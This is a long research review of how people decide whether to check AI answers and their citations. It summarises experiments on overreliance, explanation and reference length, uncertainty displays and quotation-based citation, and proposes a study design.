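Someone who expects an AI answer to be right, and would lose little if it were wrong, may reasonably accept it rather than read three web pages to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance often results from this kind of trade-off. They draw on the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh the likely benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes, often without realising it.

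If this account is right, designers can change how much people check by changing how much effort checking takes and what people gain from it. The account also implies that when evidence makes an answer look more credible, users have less reason to check it, which is a problem for cited answers.

### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words, without a formula. For a cited answer, it amounts to a simple rule. The user checks if:

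believed chance of error × chance that checking reveals the error × loss avoided > verification cost

The believed chance of error is the user's estimate, which may be far from the true error rate. The chance that checking reveals an error depends on the reference and the reader, since a clipped quotation may hide the error and a hurried reader may miss it. The loss avoided is what the user saves by catching the error, minus the effort of finding the right answer. Both sides of the comparison need the same unit, such as minutes.

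Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a more detailed version for people who check AI output at work. They multiply the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and by the net gain from redoing the task, then subtract the effort of checking. The gain accounts for the chance that the worker gets the task wrong too. They also assume that each extra bit of effort reveals fewer new errors, because people find the obvious ones first. A moderate check can therefore be better than a thorough one or none.

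Their model shows why it matters who bears the loss from a mistake. In one set of illustrative values, the AI is wrong 35% of the time, a worker who redoes the task gets it right 75% of the time, and success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The employer also gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it. If redoing the task takes 2.5 units of effort, a quick check that catches one error in ten is worth up to 0.28 units of effort to the worker, but the employer would want the worker to spend up to 2.2. A rational worker would therefore skip a check that takes 0.5 units, even though the employer would want it done. People who pass AI answers on to others are in a similar position, because someone else bears part of the loss from a mistake.

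### How convincing evidence can remove the reason to check

In a hypothetical example, a user thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes. Accepting the answer unchecked would therefore waste 2 minutes on average. The table compares three kinds of evidence the system could show.

| Evidence shown | Minutes to check | Errors revealed | Average minutes saved | Net gain in minutes |
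|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A paragraph | 0.6 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| A whole document | 3.0 | 95% | 1.9 | −1.1 |

The paragraph of evidence is the best choice here. The sentence is quicker to check but reveals too few errors. The document would reveal nearly all the errors, but the user leaves it unread because reading it would take longer than the check is worth.

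Checking the document takes 2.4 minutes longer than checking the paragraph but reveals 15 percentage points more of the errors, so the document becomes the better choice once a user would lose more than 160 minutes to a wrong answer.

Now suppose the paragraph looks so clear and detailed that a glance makes the user more confident in the answer, before comparing the two. If the user now thinks the chance of error is 5%, checking still saves 0.2 minutes on average. At 3%, checking wastes about 0.1 minutes on average, so the user accepts the answer without checking.

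Whether skipping the check is a mistake depends on the true error rate. If 3 answers in 100 are wrong, checking all 100 would take 60 minutes and save only 48, so the user is right not to check. If 10 in 100 are wrong, the same hour would save 160 minutes. Convincing evidence therefore does harm when it lowers the user's estimate of the error rate more than the error rate itself. This can easily happen with language models. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, references that a model wrote from memory scored well for convincingness even when nearly all of its answers were wrong.

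### Testing the account with mazes

If this account is right, people will check more when checking is easier or when more depends on the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

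The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. When the AI gave only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest. Following a path takes about as much effort as solving the maze when the maze is small, but far less when it is large.

People accepted more wrong exits when the AI gave its path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Written directions describe the same path but take more effort to match to the maze. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

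To test the effect of stakes, the researchers paid 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger.

In the last experiment, people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no clear preference, which showed how many credits they would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The experiment therefore measured the value of an explanation separately from overreliance. Without such a measure, the claim that people weigh the effort of checking could be circular, since we could say that anyone who didn't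 check must have found it too much effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but the results did not support this. They suggested afterwards that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but they give no way to tell in advance how hard a task must be for the path to help. They also expected the path's effect in the largest mazes to depend on how much people like mentally demanding tasks, but found no clear sign of this.

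Errors in a maze are also unusually easy to see, because noticing a line through a wall takes no expertise. Checking a cited answer can be harder, since the reader may have to judge whether a study of one drug applies to another, or whether an omitted sentence changes the meaning.

### What makes an explanation checkable

Explanations often fail to improve people's decisions because they don't help people check the AI's answer, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and looked for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. Their table has 29 entries, some from the same paper.

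| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Entries | People and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations people could check, and they marked each entry only yes or no. Measuring how long people took to check, or having the explanations classified by people who didn't know the results, would give stronger evidence.

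Two examples show the difference between evidence that verifies an answer and evidence that only makes it seem credible. To support the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a system highlights the sentence in an article that gives his birthplace. This settles the matter if the reader trusts the article. Another system judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted words would see good reason to accept a wrong answer.

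Most cited answers to factual questions are more like the Einstein example, so they should be among the easier ones to check. But some are like a variant of the maze task that Fok and Weld describe, in which several exits are open and the task is to find the closest. One highlighted path shows that an exit can be reached but not that the others are further away, so a reader would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A one-sided quotation, like the one about aspartame, has the same weakness.

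Checking can also make a correct answer look wrong. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the exit it suggested may still be reachable by another route, just as an answer can be right when its citation doesn't support it. After finding the error, the user still has to look for the right answer, which reduces the benefit of checking.

Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer always counts as overreliance. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to rely on an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by how a particular answer turned out. By this standard, a user who skips a check that isn't worth the time does nothing wrong. Counts of accepted errors are still useful for comparing designs, but they can't show on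 their own that users behaved irrationally.

### Full article, passages or explanation

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking AI answers. The researchers asked 162 people in the United States to judge 15 answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered, for example, where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

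The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking a language model for plausible errors and editing them so their style wouldn't give them away. One article reported that feeding predators reduced their raids on the nests of capercaillies, a Scottish bird, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

One group of 54 people could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

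| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

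Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People given an explanation accepted nearly every right answer and also most of the wrong ones. People given passages caught about twice as many errors but rejected about one right answer in six. They may have rejected answers when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm them.

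By the cost-benefit account, passages therefore worked roughly as they should. They cut checking time by 28% compared with the full article, without making people worse at catching errors. Explanations cut the time by 45%, but people missed far more errors.

The simple rule counts only the time that checking takes, but checking can also lead users to reject right answers, as it did here. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, those with explanations would have made the most correct judgements, about 92%, against 89% with the article and 84% with passages. They would also have accepted about six wrong answers per hundred answers, compared with two or three in the other groups. Explanations would therefore suit someone for whom rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, but they would be a poor choice for someone checking drug doses,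 where accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake.

Irons and colleagues also compared short facts, such as a location, with answers that combined information into a list or summary. For short facts, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For the more complex answers, people were more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. Accuracy with passages fell between the two, and the difference between passages and the full article could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the result fits the view that some claims need more evidence than a few paragraphs can hold.

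The explanations may have misled people by hiding errors behind reasons for the wrong answer, or by raising trust so much that people read them less critically. The trust ratings are consistent with the second possibility, but people gave those ratings at the end, so they may have trusted the AI more because they had already accepted more of its answers.

The experiment also tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had some reason to treat a favourable explanation as an independent verdict. But the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A model prompted to look for errors might have helped participants more.

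The study tests how well people check evidence but not whether they choose to. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had opened little or none of the evidence, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. In everyday use, a full article helps only people who open it, and more people might read a 25-second explanation.

### Explanations alongside evidence

An early experiment found little sign that showing an explanation together with its sources gives users both the speed of reading an explanation and the reliability of checking the sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive. GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, wrote explanations from ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

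| Shown with the claim | Minutes per claim | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation and passages | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

The columns divide the claims in the same way for every group, including those who didn't see the explanation. Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took less than half as long with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had only the claim.

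People who saw both the explanation and the passages spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they apparently read the passages. They still caught errors less often than people who had only the passages (43% against 54%). If this difference is real, the explanation must have influenced how people understood the evidence rather than whether they checked it, which the cost-benefit account doesn't easily explain. However, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and each group had only 16 people, who each saw about four wrong explanations.

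GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes on claims like these. But people might rely just as heavily on the newer model's explanations when it is wrong, and they have less reason to check when errors are rarer.

A newer study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. In it, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict, without leaving the page. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

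| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |

People with explanations opened less of the evidence, as the account predicts, but they did not use significantly more of the AI's wrong verdicts. The explanations may have helped because they quoted the evidence. For a claim that wind turbines never repay the energy used to build them, the explanation quoted a passage saying a turbine on a good site could repay it within three years. A reader could compare that quotation with the original document in a few seconds. Some participants wrote that they noticed errors in the AI's reasoning this way.

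This result doesn't rule out some harm. Each group had about 70 people, who saw four wrong verdicts each, so the study could easily have missed an increase in overreliance of several percentage points. Participants could also choose to "do more research" when in doubt, which had no downside in the experiment. Someone who needs an answer right away can't put off the decision as easily.

The placement of the evidence probably affected how much people read. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, whereas people in other experiments usually didn't open external links. Putting evidence on the same page makes it easier to check, but the task also drew attention to it. In a trial run with no time limit, people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then changed the question to focus on the AI and limited people to five minutes per claim.

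The study is also a chapter of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The thesis distinguishes whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable from whether it helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. In the cost-benefit account, a coherent explanation may discourage checking by making an error seem less likely, while a helpful one that points to the right passage can encourage checking by making it easier and more likely to reveal an error.

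### Signals that replace checking

Some systems state how certain they are, which could help users decide how much checking to do. In interviews by Warren and colleagues for *When Should I Trust This?*, several people said they would use a confidence label this way. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they would not need to check it again.

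That second interpretation is risky, because a model can display high confidence without having checked anything. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how showing a model's uncertainty affects the way people check its answers. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Some saw no information about uncertainty, while others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for individual words.

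People who saw uncertainty figures for each step checked links and searched the web less than people who saw none. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they weren't reliably more accurate. They seem to have used the figures as a substitute for outside evidence. The figures were a poor substitute because they were overconfident, as they often are in real systems, and the researchers deliberately kept them that way. The display was also an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer, and studying it may have taken some of the effort people would otherwise have put into checking.

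By contrast, showing uncertainty for individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The cost-benefit account doesn't obviously predict this. A few highlighted words may have made the rest of the answer look more certain, but the three displays differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell.

### Habit and low stakes

One objection to the cost-benefit rule is that people don't calculate. Few users could say how likely an answer is to be wrong, let alone multiply that by the chance of noticing the error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how they verify AI answers and found a mixture of approaches. One participant described something close to the rule, saying they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Another said they would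 "follow my gut instinct" if an answer seemed strange.

The account doesn't require conscious calculation. A habit of checking important or strange answers would often lead to the same choices as the rule. But in the maze experiments, people changed their behaviour within one session when the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that habit alone doesn't explain their choices.

Someone who habitually checks only strange-looking answers will miss a fluent false statement with a tidy citation, even when the stakes are high enough that weighing the risk against the effort would favor checking. Experience may not correct this habit, because users often never find out that an answer they accepted was wrong. They may then come to believe that errors are increasingly rare, even though the true rate stays the same.

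Another objection is that the experiments had low stakes. Participants in most of the maze studies earned $4 for about 20 minutes whether or not they solved the mazes, and those in the study by Irons and colleagues had no use for a dataset about capercaillies. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to decisions with serious consequences. Real stakes might make people check much more. They might also make people more anxious to avoid blame, which could lead them either to check everything or to defer to the AI.

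People opened sources far more often in experiments than in ordinary Google searches, even though the low stakes of an experiment should, on their own, lead people to check less. They may want to do what they think the researcher expects, or they may have nothing else to do with the time. Either motive could fit the idea that users weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, if we count the researcher's approval as a benefit and assume that checking feels like less effort when people have free time. But an idea that can be adjusted after the fact to fit any motive explains less than it seems to.

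A serious topic does not by itself create high stakes for study participants. *Show me the evidence* cites an earlier experiment with health questions in which people clicked on links only about 7% of the time. A wrong answer could be dangerous for a patient, but the participants were not treating patients.

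## Whether the length studies apply to cited answers

A designer who had read the research on explanation length might reason as follows:

1. Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. People respond to cited evidence as they respond to explanations.
3. Longer references will therefore make people trust answers more than they should.
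4. Designers should therefore keep references short.

The last step doesn't follow even if the others are true, because users can miss errors when a reference is short. Suppose users accept 40 of 100 wrong answers when they see one sentence of evidence. A paragraph exposes 15 of those errors, but it looks so thorough that users accept 5 wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, for a total of 30. In this invented case, the longer reference is still better even though its length inflates users' trust. The argument therefore also needs evidence that people catch at least as many errors with short references.

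### Whether more explanation is more persuasive

The best evidence that length raises confidence is still the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, who paid participants a flat fee regardless of how well they judged the answers. A later experiment with a newer model paid people for good decisions and found that showing reasoning mattered, but showing more of it did not.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw ratings for education and experience, made a decision, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, with one line of argument, and a third saw an extensive version,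 with three lines of argument for the same conclusion.

In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating for personality, which mattered more than either of the other two ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

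When participants knew more than the AI, brief reasoning raised agreement by 4 points, and two further lines of argument added only 0.4 points. Based on older research on persuasion, the researchers had expected the longer version to have a larger effect. The reasoning was about a few numerical ratings, so the additional arguments may have seemed repetitive. Still, this large preregistered experiment gives good reason to doubt that longer explanations generally persuade people more than short ones. There is stronger evidence that people trust an answer more when it comes with some reasoning.

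### Whether cited text works like an explanation

A model usually writes an explanation to justify its answer, so each extra sentence tends to support that answer. A cited page was written for some other purpose, so a longer passage from it is more likely to include something that contradicts a wrong answer. Length should therefore inflate trust less for references than for explanations. But readers may trust an outside source more than the model, so a long passage that only seems to support a wrong answer could do more harm than a long explanation.

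The experiments comparing the two kinds of text mostly support the first possibility. Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with wrong answers, while sources lowered it. Irons and colleagues found that people caught about twice as many errors with three passages as with an explanation.

The study by Si and colleagues is especially relevant because the difference in length was so large. People saw either a one-paragraph explanation or ten Wikipedia passages averaging 188 words each, nearly 1,900 words per claim. When the explanation was wrong, people did better with the passages, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply trusted whatever came with more text. A weakness of this comparison is that people who saw only the passages did not see the AI's verdict, so they had no wrong answer to accept.

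People who read the passages were more confident in their judgements than people who read explanations, even when those judgements were wrong. They may have felt that they had checked the answers themselves. Cited text can therefore make people overconfident, much as explanations can, even if it also helps them catch errors.

### Trust in answers written from retrieved sources

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied how information about sources changes people's trust in an answer. They generated two responses to each of 30 questions. The better response drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well. The weaker one came from the model's memory or from passages about a single aspect of the topic.

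Participants first read both responses and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with added information and chose again. For a third of the questions, the better response came with a list of supporting passages. For another third, it had links from each statement to a passage, and for the rest, it had a note describing how much of the topic it covered. The weaker response came with a warning, for example that it had "no traceable origin".

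Participants chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. They switched from the weaker response to the better one in 69 comparisons, of which 27 included the linked statements, 23 the list of passages and 19 the note on coverage. Łajewska and Balog write that the list of passages had the strongest effect, but slightly more of these switches occurred with the linked statements. The difference is too small to matter much, particularly since six of the 21 participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

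This is good evidence that people can change their minds about an answer when they learn where it came from, but weak evidence about how they read references. Participants could pick the better response from the warning alone, without opening a passage, and the researchers did not vary passage length. The researchers also compared better and worse responses, not true and false ones, so a participant who preferred the worse response had not necessarily accepted an error.

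The participants' comments suggest that a more thorough answer doesn't always earn more trust. Some preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. One found a broad response unhelpful because the question was only about meat dishes. Another wrote that "quoted sources look authoritative", but others said they did not care about sources when the question was a matter of opinion.

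### An experiment on passage length

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the only published experiment that varied the length of the cited passage while showing people both right and wrong answers. It tested a system that answered questions people had typed into Google and took its evidence from Wikipedia. GopherCite's developers also compared evidence of different lengths, but only with correct answers.

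One group of 75 people saw only the sentence that contained the system's answer, and another group of 75 saw the whole passage around it. Half of the answers were wrong. People gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by rejecting an answer. When the question was how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had, the first group saw a 14-word sentence saying that Netflix cancelled it after two. The second group saw a 76-word passage that also gave the show's financial losses, the names of two performers who played the same character in different seasons, and the channel that first developed the show.

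The table gives the results for people who read the evidence on a screen. The third row is calculated from the two above it.

| | One sentence | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32% | 30% |
| Right answers accepted | about 81% | about 85% |
| Median seconds per question | 10.4 | 16.1 |

The longer passages did not make people accept more wrong answers, though with groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a small increase. The passages may have helped people make slightly more correct decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people took about 55% longer to decide.

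The errors suggest that the amount of text was not the problem. About 50 questions accounted for most of the mistakes in each version of the experiment, and about 40 of these were the same across versions. For one question, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams. Many people accepted this, although the evidence gave 30 as the total for two leagues, with 15 in each. More often, the evidence was on the right subject but did not address the question. For example, the system claimed that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents, but cited a sentence about his birth and religious order.

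Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about current cited answers. Everyone saw the system's estimate of its own accuracy, such as "41 percent confident", which would have helped them even if they ignored the passage. The researchers also removed correct answers with irrelevant evidence, which real systems often produce, so the evidence was a better guide to correctness than it usually is. The extra text was often filler, as in the *Marco Polo* example, so we can learn little from the experiment about claims that need a paragraph of evidence.

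### How the older experiment's conditions affect the comparison

Steyvers and colleagues told the participants who judged trivia answers not to look them up. The published procedure includes no such instruction for those who judged multiple-choice answers, but neither group had a source to open. When people can't check an answer, they have to rely more on how it looks, so this probably exaggerates the effect of length for users who would check. This limitation matters much less for the many people who never open a source. Palod and colleagues chose people who could not verify the answers, because someone who can verify an answer may not need the explanation. That choice makes sense in a study of explanations, but a study of citations needs to measure people's ability to verify.

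The questions were also hard for the participants, which would again make them rely more on appearances. This probably exaggerates the effect of length for familiar subjects. The difficulty is realistic for the many questions people ask an AI because they don't know the answer, but readers need less prior knowledge when the answer cites evidence. Someone who has never heard of *Marco Polo* can still read that it ended after two seasons. If the evidence is technical, though, a reader without the background may be unable to judge a passage however long it is.

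Measuring confidence instead of action could make a harmless effect look harmful. Suppose a user accepts any answer they think is at least 60% likely to be right. If a longer explanation raises their estimate from 70% to 80%, they accept the answer either way, but a rise from 55% to 65% makes them accept an answer they would have rejected. An average rise in confidence doesn't show how many people crossed such a threshold. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised people's confidence in their final decisions while making them accept fewer wrong answers.

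Steyvers and colleagues did not hold completeness fixed, so the effect of length alone may be smaller than it looks. This is the biggest problem with applying their results to cited answers. It also undermines the advice to shorten references, because a designer who cuts a passage may remove the one fact that would let a reader spot an error.

Si and colleagues found some evidence that completeness matters separately from length. They showed people ten passages per claim, which contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. People judged the remaining claims less accurately, though they had just as many passages to read. Those claims don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since people who saw no evidence did no worse on them.

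The effect of the models' age is harder to predict. Newer models are right more often, so if length makes people accept more answers, a larger share of the extra answers they accept will be right. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and newer models may produce more convincing padding. People's habits may also have changed as they have read more AI text. Length seemed to have a weaker effect in the hiring experiment, which used a newer model, but that experiment differed from the older study in too many other ways to attribute the weaker effect to the model.

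### What carries over from explanations to references

The idea that apparent thoroughness can stand in for checking probably applies to cited answers, because it depends only on people taking the amount of support as a sign of its quality, whoever wrote the text. A long quotation that nobody reads could raise trust, just as unchecked citations did in the study by Ding and colleagues. There may be a limit, though, since five citations raised trust hardly more than one did.

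Steyvers and colleagues measured a change in users' confidence in unsourced answers to hard questions. The size of that change can't be used to estimate how many more errors users would accept when a quotation has three sentences instead of one. The closest direct comparison, by González and colleagues, found no increase in accepted errors.

Designers also can't take an ideal length from these studies. González and colleagues also had people listen to the same evidence, as they would with a voice assistant. Listeners made correct decisions 75.6% of the time with one sentence but only 70.4% with the whole passage, a statistically significant drop. The same passages did not reduce accuracy when people read them on a screen. Listeners may have done worse because people can't skim speech or easily go back to the relevant part. If the best length changes with the medium even when the questions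 and evidence stay the same, a figure from an experiment on explanations is unlikely to be right for references.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether designers should shorten references, researchers would need to vary the length of the passage, its completeness and the correctness of the answer independently. One question could be where the band behind the album *Telos* formed, an example from *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*. The answer is Indianapolis, and to confirm it a reader needs one sentence that connects the album to the band, Forevermore, and another that connects the band to the city.

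| | Short reference | Long reference |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | One sentence naming the band and one saying where it formed | The same two sentences among eight others about the album |
| Incomplete | Two sentences that both name the band | The same two sentences among eight others, none of which says where the band formed |

Half of the participants would see each reference with the right answer, Indianapolis, and half with a wrong one, New York City. This gives eight versions of each question. Much of the material already exists, because the study with the *Telos* example includes 1,000 claims and marks which sentences are enough to settle each one. The experiment should also include passages that seem to support a wrong answer, like the one about the National League, because real systems often select such passages.

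Participants should be able to open the full source with one click. An incomplete reference gives them good reason to open it. If fewer people open the source when the incomplete reference is long, that would be direct evidence that thoroughness discourages checking.

People would also need something to lose. The gains and losses that González and colleagues used are a good start, but reading should leave people less time to earn money. Researchers could arrange this by giving everyone 30 minutes to answer as many questions as they like. Decisions with serious consequences would be more realistic, but researchers can't ethically deliberately give wrong answers about, say, a patient's treatment.

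Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often people verify a citation successfully and how long they take. The experiment should also count how many right answers people accept, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Confidence ratings would make the results comparable with those of the older studies.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong answers with one version and 35% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,400 judgements of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person contributes several judgements. If most of the AI's answers were right, as they usually are in everyday use, participants would need to judge many more answers in total.

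The case for short references would be strongest if long ones made people accept more wrong answers whether or not the evidence was complete. If complete references helped people catch errors at both lengths, and the extra sentences only took time to read, designers should cut filler but keep every sentence needed to support the claim. Long references might instead do harm only when the evidence is incomplete, because the extra text hides what is missing. In that case, a system should check whether a reference is sufficient before adjusting its length. If people accepted wrong answers equally often in every version because they hardly read the references, changing the length would make little difference.

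## Ways to present evidence that is both complete and quick to check

A system can collect all the evidence needed to support a statement, show the most useful part beside it, and keep the rest a click away. Users then read only as much as they choose, so complete evidence need not be slow to check. But many users never open a source, so this approach works only if the part they see first doesn't mislead them.

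### Quotations beside the answer

A simple first layer is a quotation from the source, shown with the statement it supports. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues showed mock-ups of several source displays. The users wanted sources, but some found opening them too much effort, and one said they probably wouldn't click if they were in a rush. The users preferred designs that quoted the relevant words, and panels that opened within the conversation rather than over it. One liked that a quotation showed "exactly which part was taken from the source".

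These opinions about pictures come from eight people aged 16 to 29. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 adults, the average response to the statement that fact-checking AI takes too much time was 2.92 out of 5, close to neutral. Their large experiment tested source icons but not quotations, so it can't show whether quotations work better. Better support comes from the fact-checking study in which nearly everyone opened at least one document when the evidence was on the same page.

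### Finding the exact words

To show a short quotation, a system has to find the right words. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had the model choose its evidence before writing:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the source documents.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes each sentence from its group, taking the earlier sentences into account.

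Each group then becomes the reference for its sentence. The researchers compared this method with Gao and colleagues' method, which cites whole documents. Annotators judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

| Task | Text cited | Tokens cited per sentence | Seconds to check | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 | 47 | 89.3% |
| Summaries | Selected passages | 75 | 22 | 79.9% |
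| Long answers | Whole documents | 2,153 | 59 | 87.6% |
| Long answers | Selected passages | 48 | 35 | 94.4% |

Selecting passages cut checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for long answers. The cited text shrank much more, from 2,153 tokens to 48 for long answers. Nobody can read 2,153 tokens carefully in 59 seconds, so the annotators must have skimmed the documents. They also had to match the evidence to the sentence, however short the evidence was. Trimming a 48-token reference further would therefore probably save little time.

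For summaries, the selected passages fully supported fewer sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that lacked full support and found that about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected words, or in the next one.

Slobodkin and colleagues point out that readers can still fall back on the whole document. If a reader does this for the fifth of summary sentences that lack full support, and the published times are averages per sentence, checking would take about 31 seconds on average (22 + 0.2 × 47), a third less than checking every sentence against the whole document.

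This saving depends on readers noticing that a passage is incomplete. They may well click on a quotation that stops mid-thought, but they have no obvious reason to click on one that omits a condition and still reads well.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests FullCite, a system that follows each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation. An interface could show the quotation first and open the document on request.

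The simplest version prompts the model for exact quotations. A stricter version prevents the model from writing any quotation that isn't in the document. A third version lets the model finish, then replaces each near-match with the most similar passage in the document. The table compares the first and third versions on two small open models, with all scores out of 100.

| Questions | Model | Right documents | Right passages | Similarity to the claim |
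|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Qwen3-8B | 34 → 81 | 13 → 62 | 57 → 52 |
| General facts | Gemma-3-12B | 18 → 53 | 12 → 42 | 64 → 73 |
| Biomedical | Qwen3-8B | 58 → 49 | 6 → 24 | 65 → 57 |
| Biomedical | Gemma-3-12B | 37 → 43 | 29 → 21 | 69 → 72 |
| Expert questions | Qwen3-8B | 56 → 54 | 6 → 28 | 65 → 57 |
| Expert questions | Gemma-3-12B | 42 → 44 | 16 → 30 | 69 → 69 |

When Qwen's quotations were more exact, they were less similar to the claims on all three sets of questions, and Qwen was worse at citing the right documents on two of the sets. Gemma's results don't follow this pattern, and on biomedical questions they show the opposite. More exact quotations therefore don't always reduce document coverage or similarity to the claim.

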